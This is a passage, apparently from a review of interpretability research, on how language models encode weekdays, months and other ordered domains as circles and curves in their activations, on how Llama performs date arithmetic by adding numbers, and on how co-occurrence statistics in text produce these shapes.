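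Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same general pattern. But the clusters didn't separate cleanly for adjacent days, the pairs that matter most for the continuity claim, because the spokes were too close together. The activations also follow the spokes only loosely. Their average distance from the nearest spoke was 0.19 to 0.22, not much less than the 0.25 expected if their angles were spread evenly around the circle.

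Another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues suggests that uncertainty has its own dimension. They asked Llama-3.1-70B questions that involved adding as many as 20 days, and larger numbers made the model less certain. The activations formed several circles, arranged roughly in a cylinder. Moving around any one circle still changed the day in order, while moving to the circles for larger numbers spread the probability over more answers.

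### Ordinary text

These tests use two guesses about what the gaps might contain, while Gupta and colleagues' excerpts of web text provide a broader search. In those excerpts, the activations formed seven groups once the researchers had subtracted the average shift that each context caused. This subtraction wouldn't hide a rotation around the circle, because rotating the seven days moves them in different directions and leaves their average in the same place. The remaining scatter was only about half the distance from a day to the midpoint between it and its neighbour.

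However, the excerpts all end with the name of a day, and English speakers often give the time after the day, as in "Tuesday night". A transformer's activation at "Tuesday" can't reflect a word that comes later. Activations at the following word might therefore fall in the gaps, though this looks unlikely. Gupta and colleagues found that at later tokens the circle shrank to about a tenth of its size and the day was usually hard to identify.

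### A quantity with values in between

The results are different for a continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers could therefore vary the distribution's mean and standard deviation, or spread, and examine how the activations changed.

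As the mean varied from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 produced another, and similar curves appeared in other models. Here the gaps can be filled with real inputs, since a list with a mean of 350 is as easy to generate as one with a mean of 300 or 400.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise the different means. They could estimate the probe direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400, without training on 350. They point out that you wouldn't expect this to work with probes for cats, dogs and horses, because those categories have no continuous order.

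The steering results for distributions are easier to interpret than those for weekdays, because a blend of two distributions looks different from a distribution in between. Suppose the two distributions have means of 300 and 700, and each has a standard deviation of 100. An equal mix has a mean of 500, but it has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224. A true intermediate distribution would have one peak at 500 and a standard deviation of 100. When Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line, the output was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. When they steered along the fitted curve, the output stayed close to the intended distribution. Weekdays have no intermediate answer, so an even split between Tuesday and Wednesday could be either a blend or something in between.

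This steering took place at the last layer, and the curve already included activations for a mean of 500, so, like the weekday experiment, it doesn't show how earlier layers would treat an unfamiliar point. But together with the real inputs and the probes, it is good evidence that intermediate positions represent intermediate means. The researchers caution that they studied only numerical tasks, and that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

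When the mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's output mean adjusted quickly, but the output's spread widened and then took about 300 tokens to recover. Even on a continuous curve, being unsure between two values is different from representing the value halfway between them.

Limited evidence suggests continuity for images too. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested a vision-language model on three sequences of 11 images, in which yellow gradually became red, a line grew into a square, and a standing figure rotated until it was lying down. The activations changed in a way consistent with continuity, even though training on words could have forced them into separate categories. Three sequences are too few to show how general this is.

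### Whether the week should be continuous

Seven separate states may represent the week more faithfully than a continuous circle. The day of the week stays the same from one midnight to the next, then changes at once. By Modell and colleagues' rule, the days should therefore appear as seven separate points. A continuous circle would match a different domain, time within the week, in which Tuesday evening is closer to Wednesday morning than to Tuesday morning.

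Llama seems to represent the day and the hour in separate parts of the activation. This would suit text, which often gives the two separately, but it may lose some of time's structure. If the hours lie in order along a line, 11 pm on Tuesday and 1 am on Wednesday are near opposite ends of it, though they are only two hours apart.

Gupta and colleagues' results are compatible with the claim about arrangement, and they don't conclude that the circle is meaningless. Seven states can be in calendar order even if the points between them represent nothing. The researchers also warn that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete, and suggest testing colours next. Their evidence against continuity therefore applies to weekdays, but not to curves in general.

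Without continuity, it is less obvious why the order of the days would be useful. Seven plateaus would distinguish the days just as well in any order, so the circle would have to be useful for representing relations between the days, such as which one comes next.

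## Whether the model calculates with the weekday and month circles

A circle of months would suit date calculations. If month number m is at 30m degrees, August is at 240°. Adding six months is a half-turn, which leads to 60°, the position of February. The calculation needs no special step to cross the new year. Small networks trained only on modular addition can work this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that adds modulo 113.

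Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months too, but it adds August's number, 8, to 6 and converts the total, 14, to February.

### Carrying, labelling and ordering

The statement that a model "uses" its month circle can mean three things:

- The circle carries information, so that the position of an activation shows which month the question named. This can be true even if no later layer reads the position.
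- Later layers read the position, but only to tell the months apart. They could then find the answer in a table with one entry for each combination of month and number of months to add. If the months were in scrambled order around the circle, a suitably rewritten table would work just as well. This is label use.
- A later step works only because the months are in order. For rotation to work, the same half-turn must take August to February and March to September, and on a scrambled circle no single turn does both. This is order use.

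GPT-2 has circles that carry information about the day and month, but it can't do the arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is a case of order use, because a single transformation has to line up every count with a slightly larger line width. The claim that a model calculates with the weekday and month circles also requires order use, and the interventions of Engels and colleagues establish only label use.

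### Crossing the new year

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B which month, weekday or hour comes a given number of steps after another. When this number, the offset, was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of the questions about months, 92 percent of those about weekdays and 97 percent of those about hours.

Rotation should be equally easy from any starting point. But Llama answered all the month questions correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, and only 55 percent when it fell in a later one. Part of this gap comes from long offsets, which went up to 24 months. With offsets of at most 12 months, the reported figures imply 67 percent accuracy on questions that cross the new year. The equivalent gap for weekdays is small, 89 percent compared with 95.

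These errors suggest that the model treats January as a starting point, but they depend on which model is tested and how the question is worded. The slightly older Llama 3 8B got almost every month question right with the prompt that Engels and colleagues used. Mistral 7B made 19 mistakes on the same questions, and 17 of those answers were exactly one month too early. If Mistral had memorized each answer separately, it wouldn't often be off by exactly one month, so it probably uses the order of the months somewhere in its calculation. But it could make the same mistake by moving one step too few around a circle or by adding one too few in ordinary arithmetic.

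### Where the month meets the offset

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of directions so that patching an activation only along those directions has a predicted effect. For example, they patched from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the chosen directions hold the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October. They searched the last token of the question separately for the starting value, the offset and the answer.

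Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the starting value or the offset had the predicted effect in 93 to 99 percent of test pairs, depending on the task. Just after that MLP, patching the starting month mostly failed, but patching the answer worked in 85 to 98 percent of pairs across the three tasks. The model therefore combines the starting value and the offset in layer 18. The answer appeared at the same place in plain sums such as "6 + 8 =". These percentages may be somewhat too high, because there were only 98 weekday questions and 288 month questions, so the test pairs must mostly have reused questions from training.

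If the model rotated the weekday circle, the circle should be present at the last token in layer 18. But Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably read a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. This is only moderate evidence against rotation, because they probed only the five leading principal components. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's circle for the answer doesn't show up in the leading components, so the probe could have missed a circle in layer 18 of Llama.

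### Swapping months and sums

Patching between month questions and ordinary sums gives much better evidence. On a circle of twelve months, totals of 3 and 15 share a position because both mean March. A model that only rotated this circle would therefore not distinguish between the two totals.

Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into sums at layer 18. Patching from "six months after August" made the model answer 14, whatever the original sum was. Totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. Across the month questions, the model gave the expected total in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never responded with a month. The model often had the right total even for month questions it answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", where the total is 30. Patching from these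 questions produced the correct total 63 percent of the time.

They also patched in the other direction. After a patch from "6 + 8 =", the model should answer any month question with "February". On month questions, the patch produced the predicted answer about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. In all three domains, the predicted answer appeared at least 40 percent of the time.

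### Decimal circles in a calendar question

Feucht and colleagues then trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total for various periods. When they applied these probes to month questions at layer 18, they again found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Nothing in the calendar repeats every ten months, so these circles must belong to a general representation of numbers.

Next, they steered the model by moving the activation to the position for a different total on all the relevant circles at once. In "four months after March", for example, the total is 7, so the answer is July. Moving the activation to the position for 6 should change the answer to June. On average, the output moved to the intended month, and steering also worked for weekdays and hours.

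But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and the results varied between questions. Steering largely failed for "three months after January" and mostly worked for "seven months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the magnification. The steering shows that these circles can control the answer, but it doesn't show that they do so alone at their natural size.

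The weekday results are messier because the days have no standard numbering. Totals patched from weekday questions into sums came out 4 too high if Monday is 1, as though the model counted Monday as 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which Feucht and colleagues couldn't explain. Both results may reflect the same numbering. If Monday is 5, the next Saturday is 10 and the Friday after that is 16. The weekday steering used only circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where the numbers 10 to 16 have the same positions as 0 to 6.

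### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that calculate the total. They selected the 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 percent of that MLP's neurons, whose output overlapped unusually strongly with the directions they had found for the answers to plain sums. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with these neurons switched off, and with all the others in that MLP switched off instead. The offsets are at most one cycle.

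| Task | Unchanged model | The 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The same few neurons therefore do much of the computation in all four tasks. But accuracy on the calendar questions stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

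The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven months after June" and "seven hours after 06:00", because June is month 6. Each neuron pushes the activation in a particular direction in the plane of its group's circle, and the pushes within a group add up to an arrow that points to the total's position. Two neurons with period 2 help separate odd totals from even ones. When the researchers switched off just those two, probability shifted from the correct answer to its neighbours.

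Some of these neurons may also perform the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in their study of addition. Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the activation. For cyclic questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting value and the other on the offset. But in plain sums both readings depend on both numbers, so this evidence doesn't show whether the model uses the Clock algorithm or a rival such as Pizza.

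Llama therefore seems to calculate with circles, and the order of values around them probably matters. But these circles represent numbers, and the month circle is not one of them.

### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues don't explain how the model converts a total of 14 to February. The order of the months around the circle could still matter at this step. If the model placed every total n at 30n degrees, 14 would land on the same point as 2.

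The errors suggest that the model has no such general rule. For months, it was right for every total up to 12, for 68 percent of totals from 13 to 24, and for only 31 percent of larger ones. A rule based on angles should work as well for 30 as for 6, unless the larger totals were less accurate. It looks more as if the model learned a set of conversions, and learned them well only for small totals. Llama also did badly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24.

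The study covers only one model and three domains, and every question required counting forward. The researchers didn't ask for the month four months before July, or for the number of months from July to September. The model might use the circle differently to find the distance between two months, because that requires comparing two positions.

It's also unclear how far the result extends to the models that Engels and colleagues tested. Levy and Geva found circles for decimal digits in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so those models have some of what the same method requires, but this doesn't show that they use it for dates.

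### Why both methods fit the earlier interventions

Engels and colleagues changed the answers to date questions by moving a day or month to a different position on its circle. They concluded that models use the circles to solve modular arithmetic problems. That seems to conflict with the finding that Llama adds ordinary numbers, but both methods predict the results of their interventions.

Suppose the question asks for six months after August, and a researcher moves the activation at "August" to April's position. If the model rotates the activation around the circle, it starts at 120°, makes a half-turn and reaches 300°, which is October. If it adds numbers, it converts April to 4, adds 6 and gets 10, which is also October. Both methods add months correctly, so they predict the same answer for every such replacement. The interventions therefore show that the model gets the starting month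 from the circle, but not how it calculates the answer.

The two studies also examined different places in the model. Engels and colleagues intervened early, at the token that names the day or month, while Feucht and colleagues found the addition later, at the last token. Between those points, a model that adds numbers has to convert the month to a number. It could do this with a table of twelve entries, which would use the month's representation only as a label.

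A linear transformation of the month circle alone couldn't do the conversion, because its output would repeat every twelve months and the conversion requires number circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. Llama could instead get the number from another part of the activation. Engels and colleagues removed all other information about the month at that token and the answers still changed, but they tested different models.

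When Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday's activation steadily around its circle in Llama-3.1-8B, the effect changed in steps. This result would also fit the idea that the model uses the activation as a label for the day. If later layers use only the identity of the day, every position close to Tuesday should have much the same effect.

### Scrambling the days

To separate label use from order use, researchers need an experiment in which the two predict different answers, such as one that gives the model a new order of days in the prompt. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one, then asked questions such as which day comes one step after Monday. In Google's Gemma-31B, the activations kept the calendar order at the day's own token but followed the new order by the end of the prompt. At the end of the prompt, distances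 between the days had an average correlation of 0.87 with those on the new circle and −0.03 with those on the calendar circle.

David and Fomin then replaced one day's activation with another's. The model's output was the day that followed the replacement in the new order. They interpret this as evidence that the model uses the new map. But looking up the replacement in the stated list would give the same output, so this result has the same ambiguity as the earlier interventions. It does suggest that the model used the calendar circle only to label the days in this task, since no single rotation of that circle gives the correct next day for every starting day. The new order dominated clearly only in the larger models, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't form the new circle.

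In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues gave a model examples from a new circle linking days that aren't neighbours in the calendar. The calendar circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model still did well on the new task, so the most prominent circle in a plot may not be the one that matters for the task.

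A more direct test would scramble the days' positions on the circle. Researchers could add a fixed step after an early layer that moves each day to another day's position, so that the seven days remain as distinguishable as before. They could then briefly retrain the later layers on some combinations of day and offset, and test the model on the rest. Without retraining, the later layers would not have adapted to the new positions, and the model would answer as though the question had named a different day.

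If the later layers read positions as labels and convert them to numbers, they need to relearn only seven labels, so the answers should recover even for combinations left out of the retraining. If the layers rotate the circle, those combinations should stay wrong, because no single rotation would now move every day two days later. As a control, the researchers could rotate all the days by the same amount, which preserves their order, and the answers should recover under either method. The researchers would have to limit the retraining, or the later layers could learn to put the days back in order before using them. None of these studies included this test.

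Rotation would still work with some scrambled orders. In the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, for example, "one day later" is still the same turn from every day. Of the 5,040 ways to assign the days to the seven positions, 42 have this property, and a fair test would have to avoid them.

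## How regularities in text produce the shapes

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the circular arrangement of months in language models' activations to how often the names of the months appear near each other in text. Date arithmetic is a poor explanation for the circle, because Llama-3.1-8B has it but adds months as ordinary numbers, and GPT-2 has it but can't add months at all.

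### A table of intervals

The theory starts with a table that has a row and a column for each month. Each entry compares how often two words appear close together with how often they would do so by chance:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j occur within 16 words of each other, with more weight for closer pairs. The entry for two words is 0 if they appear together as often as they would by chance, and 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as that. Because each entry is relative to chance, a month doesn't get high entries just by being mentioned a lot.

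In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February have about the same entry as November and December, and the entries fall as the interval grows. Storan and colleagues checked this in their smaller sample of Wikipedia, where the average for each interval predicted the individual entries with an R² of 0.87.

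This regularity has a mathematical consequence. Take a wave cos(θm), where m is the number of the month and θ is a multiple of 30°, so that the wave fits into the year a whole number of times. To multiply the table by the wave, add up the wave's values at all twelve months, weighting each by its entry in the row for month m. If the entry for an interval of d months is always C(d), the result is

Σ C(d) cos(θ(m + d)) = cos(θm) · Σ C(d) cos(θd)

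The angle-addition identity also produces sine terms, but these cancel because C is the same for d months ahead and d months back. Multiplying the wave by the table therefore gives back the same wave, scaled by λ = Σ C(d) cos(θd). This makes the wave an eigenvector of the table and λ its eigenvalue. The same is true of sines, so sines and cosines diagonalise the table, meaning the table is a sum of separate waves, each weighted by its eigenvalue.

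Word embeddings turn these waves into coordinates. Training methods such as word2vec pull together the vectors of words that often appear together and push other vectors apart. Karkada and other colleagues showed in 2025 that the resulting vectors are close to those whose inner products best reproduce the table. If the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce it exactly, the best choice keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each becomes one coordinate, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. A sine and a cosine with the same period have equal eigenvalues, so both are normally kept, and the pair with the longest period places the months on a circle.

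### Why the circle is the largest component

The calculation so far doesn't show which wave is strongest. That depends on how co-occurrence falls with the interval, and in Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential. Karkada and colleagues measure time on a scale where the whole year has length 2. Over an interval of σ on this scale, the excess co-occurrence drops to about 37 percent. For a large number of evenly spaced values, such as the 365 dates, the amplitude of the pair that completes n waves a year is

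aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)]

If σ = 1, which is six months, the formula gives these values:

| Waves per year (n) | Amplitude (aₙ) | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 4% |

The first pair of waves traces the circle, so a plot of the two leading components shows only a circle. The second pair makes the third component rise and fall twice in each trip around, which bends the circle into a saddle. Modell and colleagues found this bend when they redrew the month circle in three dimensions. The faster waves add finer ripples.

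A clear circle requires co-occurrence to fall slowly. If σ were 0.1, or about 18 days, the first two pairs would account for 20 and 16 percent of the variance, and a two-dimensional plot would miss most of the structure.

### Years and states

Years don't repeat, so their waves have to fit a line with two ends. The slowest wave rises from the earliest years to the latest and levels off near both ends. The next wave peaks in the middle and falls on either side. The two trace an open arch when plotted against each other. With σ = 1, the first would account for about 45 percent of the variance and the second for about 20 percent. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020, and similar ones in Gemma 2 2B.

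A linear probe can read a date from a curve because a sum of waves can approximate a straight timeline, even though no single coordinate is one. Each extra wave improves the approximation. For domains that repeat, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is the number of dimensions of the domain. By this bound, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

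For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The states don't form a regular grid, so the researchers had to compute the waves numerically. The strongest waves vary slowly across the map, and the leading components of word embeddings and of Gemma's activations look similar to these waves. This is weaker evidence than the results for months and years, because the researchers judged the match and chose the theory's two constants by eye.

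### Erasing the months' own statistics

The month circle can form even without the co-occurrences between months that come from lists such as "January, February, March". Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the entry for every pair of months to zero, as though months appeared together only by chance. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and the inner products between their vectors came close to the erased entries.

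The information survives in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the time of year t, which affects how often each seasonal word occurs:

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is the word's peak season, and g is a curve that is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, how often they appear together depends only on the time between their peaks. Suppose every seasonal word is twice as common as usual at its peak and absent six months later, following a cosine in between. Two words with the same peak would then appear together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, words that peak three months apart would appear together as often as chance predicts, and words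 that peak six months apart would do so half as often.

This explains why the circle is hard to remove. Its eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words, while erasing the months' own statistics changes only 144 entries. In a smaller test, the researchers could recover a circle from the months plus ten seasonal words, but not from the months plus the words "one" to "seventeen". They identified seasonal words partly by their links to the months in calendar order, so the smaller test doesn't show that a model would find those words unaided. The full-vocabulary test doesn't have this weakness.

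### What carries over to language models

The proofs apply only to word embeddings. The basic version assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative when the table is built from Wikipedia. A weaker assumption still gives the same waves. In practice, the theory predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes well but usually gets their overall size wrong.

For language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes also appear in their activations. There is no proof that they must, because a transformer's activation at "March" depends on all the preceding text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested how much averages can still predict. For each attention head, they measured the average attention from one kind of token to another over a large body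 of text. They combined these averages with the model's own weights to predict each token's average activation from layer to layer. This worked well in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and better than a version based on co-occurrence.

That comparison favours average attention because it comes from the trained model, while co-occurrence comes from the text alone. Adler and colleagues also found that the two are strongly correlated, which may be why co-occurrence predicts the shapes as well as it does. Early in training, replacing all the attention in three Pythia models with its averages did not make the models' predictions worse. It began to make them worse at about the stage when models learn to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. The theory of Karkada and colleagues is therefore most plausible for models early in training and for averages over many contexts.

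### Words that have to share space

Co-occurrence leads to a circle only if the words share dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows this with small autoencoders, networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. In one experiment, the input had 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared, although the correlations in the data hadn't changed.

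The researchers then trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. One with 1,000 dimensions arranged the months in a circle. The overlap between features helps here, although the usual account of superposition treats any overlap as noise. "December" partly activates "Christmas", which improves the reconstruction when both are present. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the reconstruction doesn't wrongly include it. As the researchers added dimensions, the months stopped forming a circle while Roman numerals were still in order, so the amount of shared structure depends on the words as well as on the size of the network.

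Circles and maps can also appear without any correlation between inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative direction of two US cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe could locate cities it hadn't been trained on with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the map's directions in activation space, and to 22 percent when they removed only those directions.

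A map can come from what a network has to compute as well as from which words appear together. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing these sources by checking whether the map's shape matches the co-occurrence statistics. The circle of months matches them, which favours the explanation from text. But the check can't rule out a contribution from computation, because working with dates would favour the same order.

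### Layouts learned from a prompt

Park and colleagues found layouts that could not have come directly from the training text. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbours on the grid. As the list grew, the average activations for the words formed a grid in the two leading components. In a similar experiment with words arranged in a circle, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the circle.

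To track the change, the researchers added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. This sum reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list didn't explain how accuracy improved. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces these layouts and reports that models have difficulty using them.

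Wurgaft and colleagues argue that training statistics don't explain how shapes form for such unfamiliar inputs. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model computes co-occurrence statistics from the prompt itself, by a process similar to the one that produces word embeddings. This would extend their theory to new layouts, but they haven't shown that the model computes these statistics.

The grid is wider in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to uneven word frequency, since a random walk visits each inner word twice as often as each corner. But Karkada and colleagues get a similar distortion from a grid on which co-occurrence depends only on distance. The edges alone can therefore cause the distortion, so it isn't clear evidence that word frequency affects the grid's shape. A walk that visited every word equally often would separate the two explanations.

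### What has to be predicted

Co-occurrence describes pairs of words, but language models learn to predict the next token from everything before it. Another line of research starts from that task. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines a predictive vector, which contains all the information in the text so far about what will follow. Contexts with similar predictive vectors lead to similar predictions, and in 2024 Shai and colleagues found that they also have similar activations in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. On this view, the activations for "March" and "April" are close because similar text follows the two words, and co-occurrence captures part of that similarity.

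*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tests the idea with random walks on a grid. Each walk had 20 steps and had to end at a set point. The networks received the moves (left, right, up and down) without coordinates and learned to predict the next move. After the first attention step, the transformers' activations contained a map. The average horizontal and vertical displacement per move and the logarithm of the number of moves together explained 86 to 99 percent of the variance in these activations. Later layers converted the map into probabilities for the next move.

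The map contained more information than the transformers needed to predict the next move. In one version, obstacles blocked left and right moves at three positions, so the next-move probabilities were identical at all three. The transformers still represented the positions differently, which helps with predicting later moves. This fits the view that the geometry reflects predictions about the whole future, not only the next token.

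But the need to predict doesn't determine the layout by itself. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update a running summary. These networks predicted just as well, and probes could read the position from them, but they mixed the position with other information and had no separate stage for the map. The researchers conclude that transformers build the map because attention can easily average past moves. The walks are much simpler than language, but they show that two networks can track the same world equally well even if only one lays it out as a distinct map.

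### The calendar or the writing about it

If the shapes come from text, they match the calendar only as far as the text does. The match is usually good because the seasons affect what people do and therefore what they write about. But what they write also depends on where they live. A corpus written mostly in Australia should give the same circle of months, with "ski" near July instead of December.

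In word embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars. Calendar years are all about the same length, but Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years appear together in an unusual pattern. How names are written can also affect activations. Gemma processes each digit separately, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations. Its leading component for US states reflects whether the name has two tokens, as "West Virginia" does.

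Chords can be ordered by pitch or by how they are used in harmony. Storan and colleagues computed embeddings for the 24 major and minor chords from 371 Bach chorales. C is next to C sharp in pitch, but in Bach's harmony C major appears much more often with F major and G major, its neighbours on the circle of fifths. Both orders use the same twelve steps, and both satisfy the assumption that only the interval matters. The leading plane of the embeddings was the circle of fifths because of how Bach used the chords. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

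*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports that most of the open models tested, each with about 100 billion parameters, represent stars and constellations on a sphere. In all but one model, a probe could estimate the positions of objects it wasn't trained on, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees, depending on the model.

Storan and colleagues looked for text that could produce such a sphere. In a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, how often two objects appeared together was almost unrelated to how close they are in the sky (correlation 0.01). Many of the names, such as Cancer and Phoenix, usually mean something else in ordinary text. In four guides for stargazers, totalling only 131,000 tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Embeddings computed from the guides placed objects at an average cosine of 0.55 to their true positions,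 compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. The average cosine was 0.92 for activations from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model.

The match shows that some astronomy writing has this structure, but not that astronomy writing in general does, because the researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books for having statistics that followed the sky. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, or roughly 4 to 8 million tokens, was enough to match the model's accuracy. A large model's training data could easily include that much.

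The sphere reflects only one real structure, the directions of stars as seen from Earth, which stargazing guides also use to arrange them. It leaves out their distances from Earth, so two stars that are neighbours on the sphere can be hundreds of light years apart.

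## Other encodings that would do the same work

A network could encode the months in many ways and still answer calendar questions correctly, so finding one particular encoding in a model is weak evidence that the task requires it.

### Six ways to encode the months

The table compares six encodings. Every month is one unit from the centre, except on the line, which runs from −1 to 1. The reordered circle puts each month at five times its usual angle. The pair of circles has periods of 3 and 4 months, and no two months share a position on both. The digit encoding puts the last digit on a circle and gives the tens digit its own direction.

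| Encoding | Dimensions | Distance between adjacent months | Smallest distance between any two months | Likeliest error | Adding k months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per month | 12 | 1.41 | 1.41 | any month | reshuffle the 12 directions |
| Line | 1 | 0.18, but 2 from December to January | 0.18 | one month | move along, then subtract 12 if past December |
| Circle in calendar order | 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | one month | turn by 30k° |
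| Reordered circle | 2 | 1.93 | 0.52 | five months | turn by 150k° |
| Two circles | 4 | 1.58 | 1.00 | three months | turn by 120k° and 90k° |
| Digits | 3 | 0.44, or 1.48 where the tens digit changes | 0.44 | one month | add with carrying, then subtract 12 if past December |

If a later layer picks the month whose point is closest to the activation, it will be right as long as noise shifts the activation by less than half the smallest distance between two months' points. That limit is 0.71 with one direction per month and 0.26 on the calendar circle. Errors on the circle are milder, though, because they give the month before or after instead of an arbitrary one.

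Errors can therefore hint at the encoding. For example, Mistral 7B tends to answer one month too early, which fits a line, digits or a calendar circle better than the reordered circle, unless the error occurs later, in the arithmetic. Comparing distances, as Tiblias and colleagues did for several shapes, is more direct, but it can only identify an encoding that is among the candidates.

### A circle that adds correctly in the wrong order

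A circle can preserve the week's arithmetic without preserving which days are next to each other. This happens if we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place each day at three times its usual angle.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar circle | 0° | 51° | 103° | 154° | 206° | 257° | 309° |
| Tripled circle | 0° | 154° | 309° | 103° | 257° | 51° | 206° |

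Addition still works exactly. The angle for d + e is the sum of the angles for d and e, and sums that go past Sunday still land on the right day because seven days make three full turns. For example, Tuesday is at 154° and three days is a turn of 103°. These add up to 257°, the position of Friday.

But the order around the circle is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday. Neighbours on the circle are two days apart, and consecutive days are almost opposite each other, at a distance of 1.95 on a circle of radius 1. The tripled circle mirrors the algebra of the week just as well as the calendar circle does, but it doesn't mirror which days are adjacent.

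This is possible because a step of one day has no special role in addition. Since seven is prime, steps of any size from one to six days visit the whole week before repeating. Multiplying the angles by 4, 5 or 6 gives mirror images of the circles for 3, 2 and 1, so a seven-day circle has three layouts that are equally good for addition. A twelve-month circle has two, the calendar circle and the reordered one in the first table.

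An encoding can also keep the days in calendar order around a circle but space them unevenly. If Monday to Friday are crowded into one half and Saturday and Sunday are spread over the other, no single rotation moves every day to the next.

If models needed their circles only for arithmetic, we would have no reason to expect the circles to follow calendar order. They do follow it in several language models, so the order needs another explanation.

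### Networks trained only to add

Small networks trained only on modular addition do use reordered circles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered the training sums correctly but failed on the others until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times, a kind of delay known as grokking.

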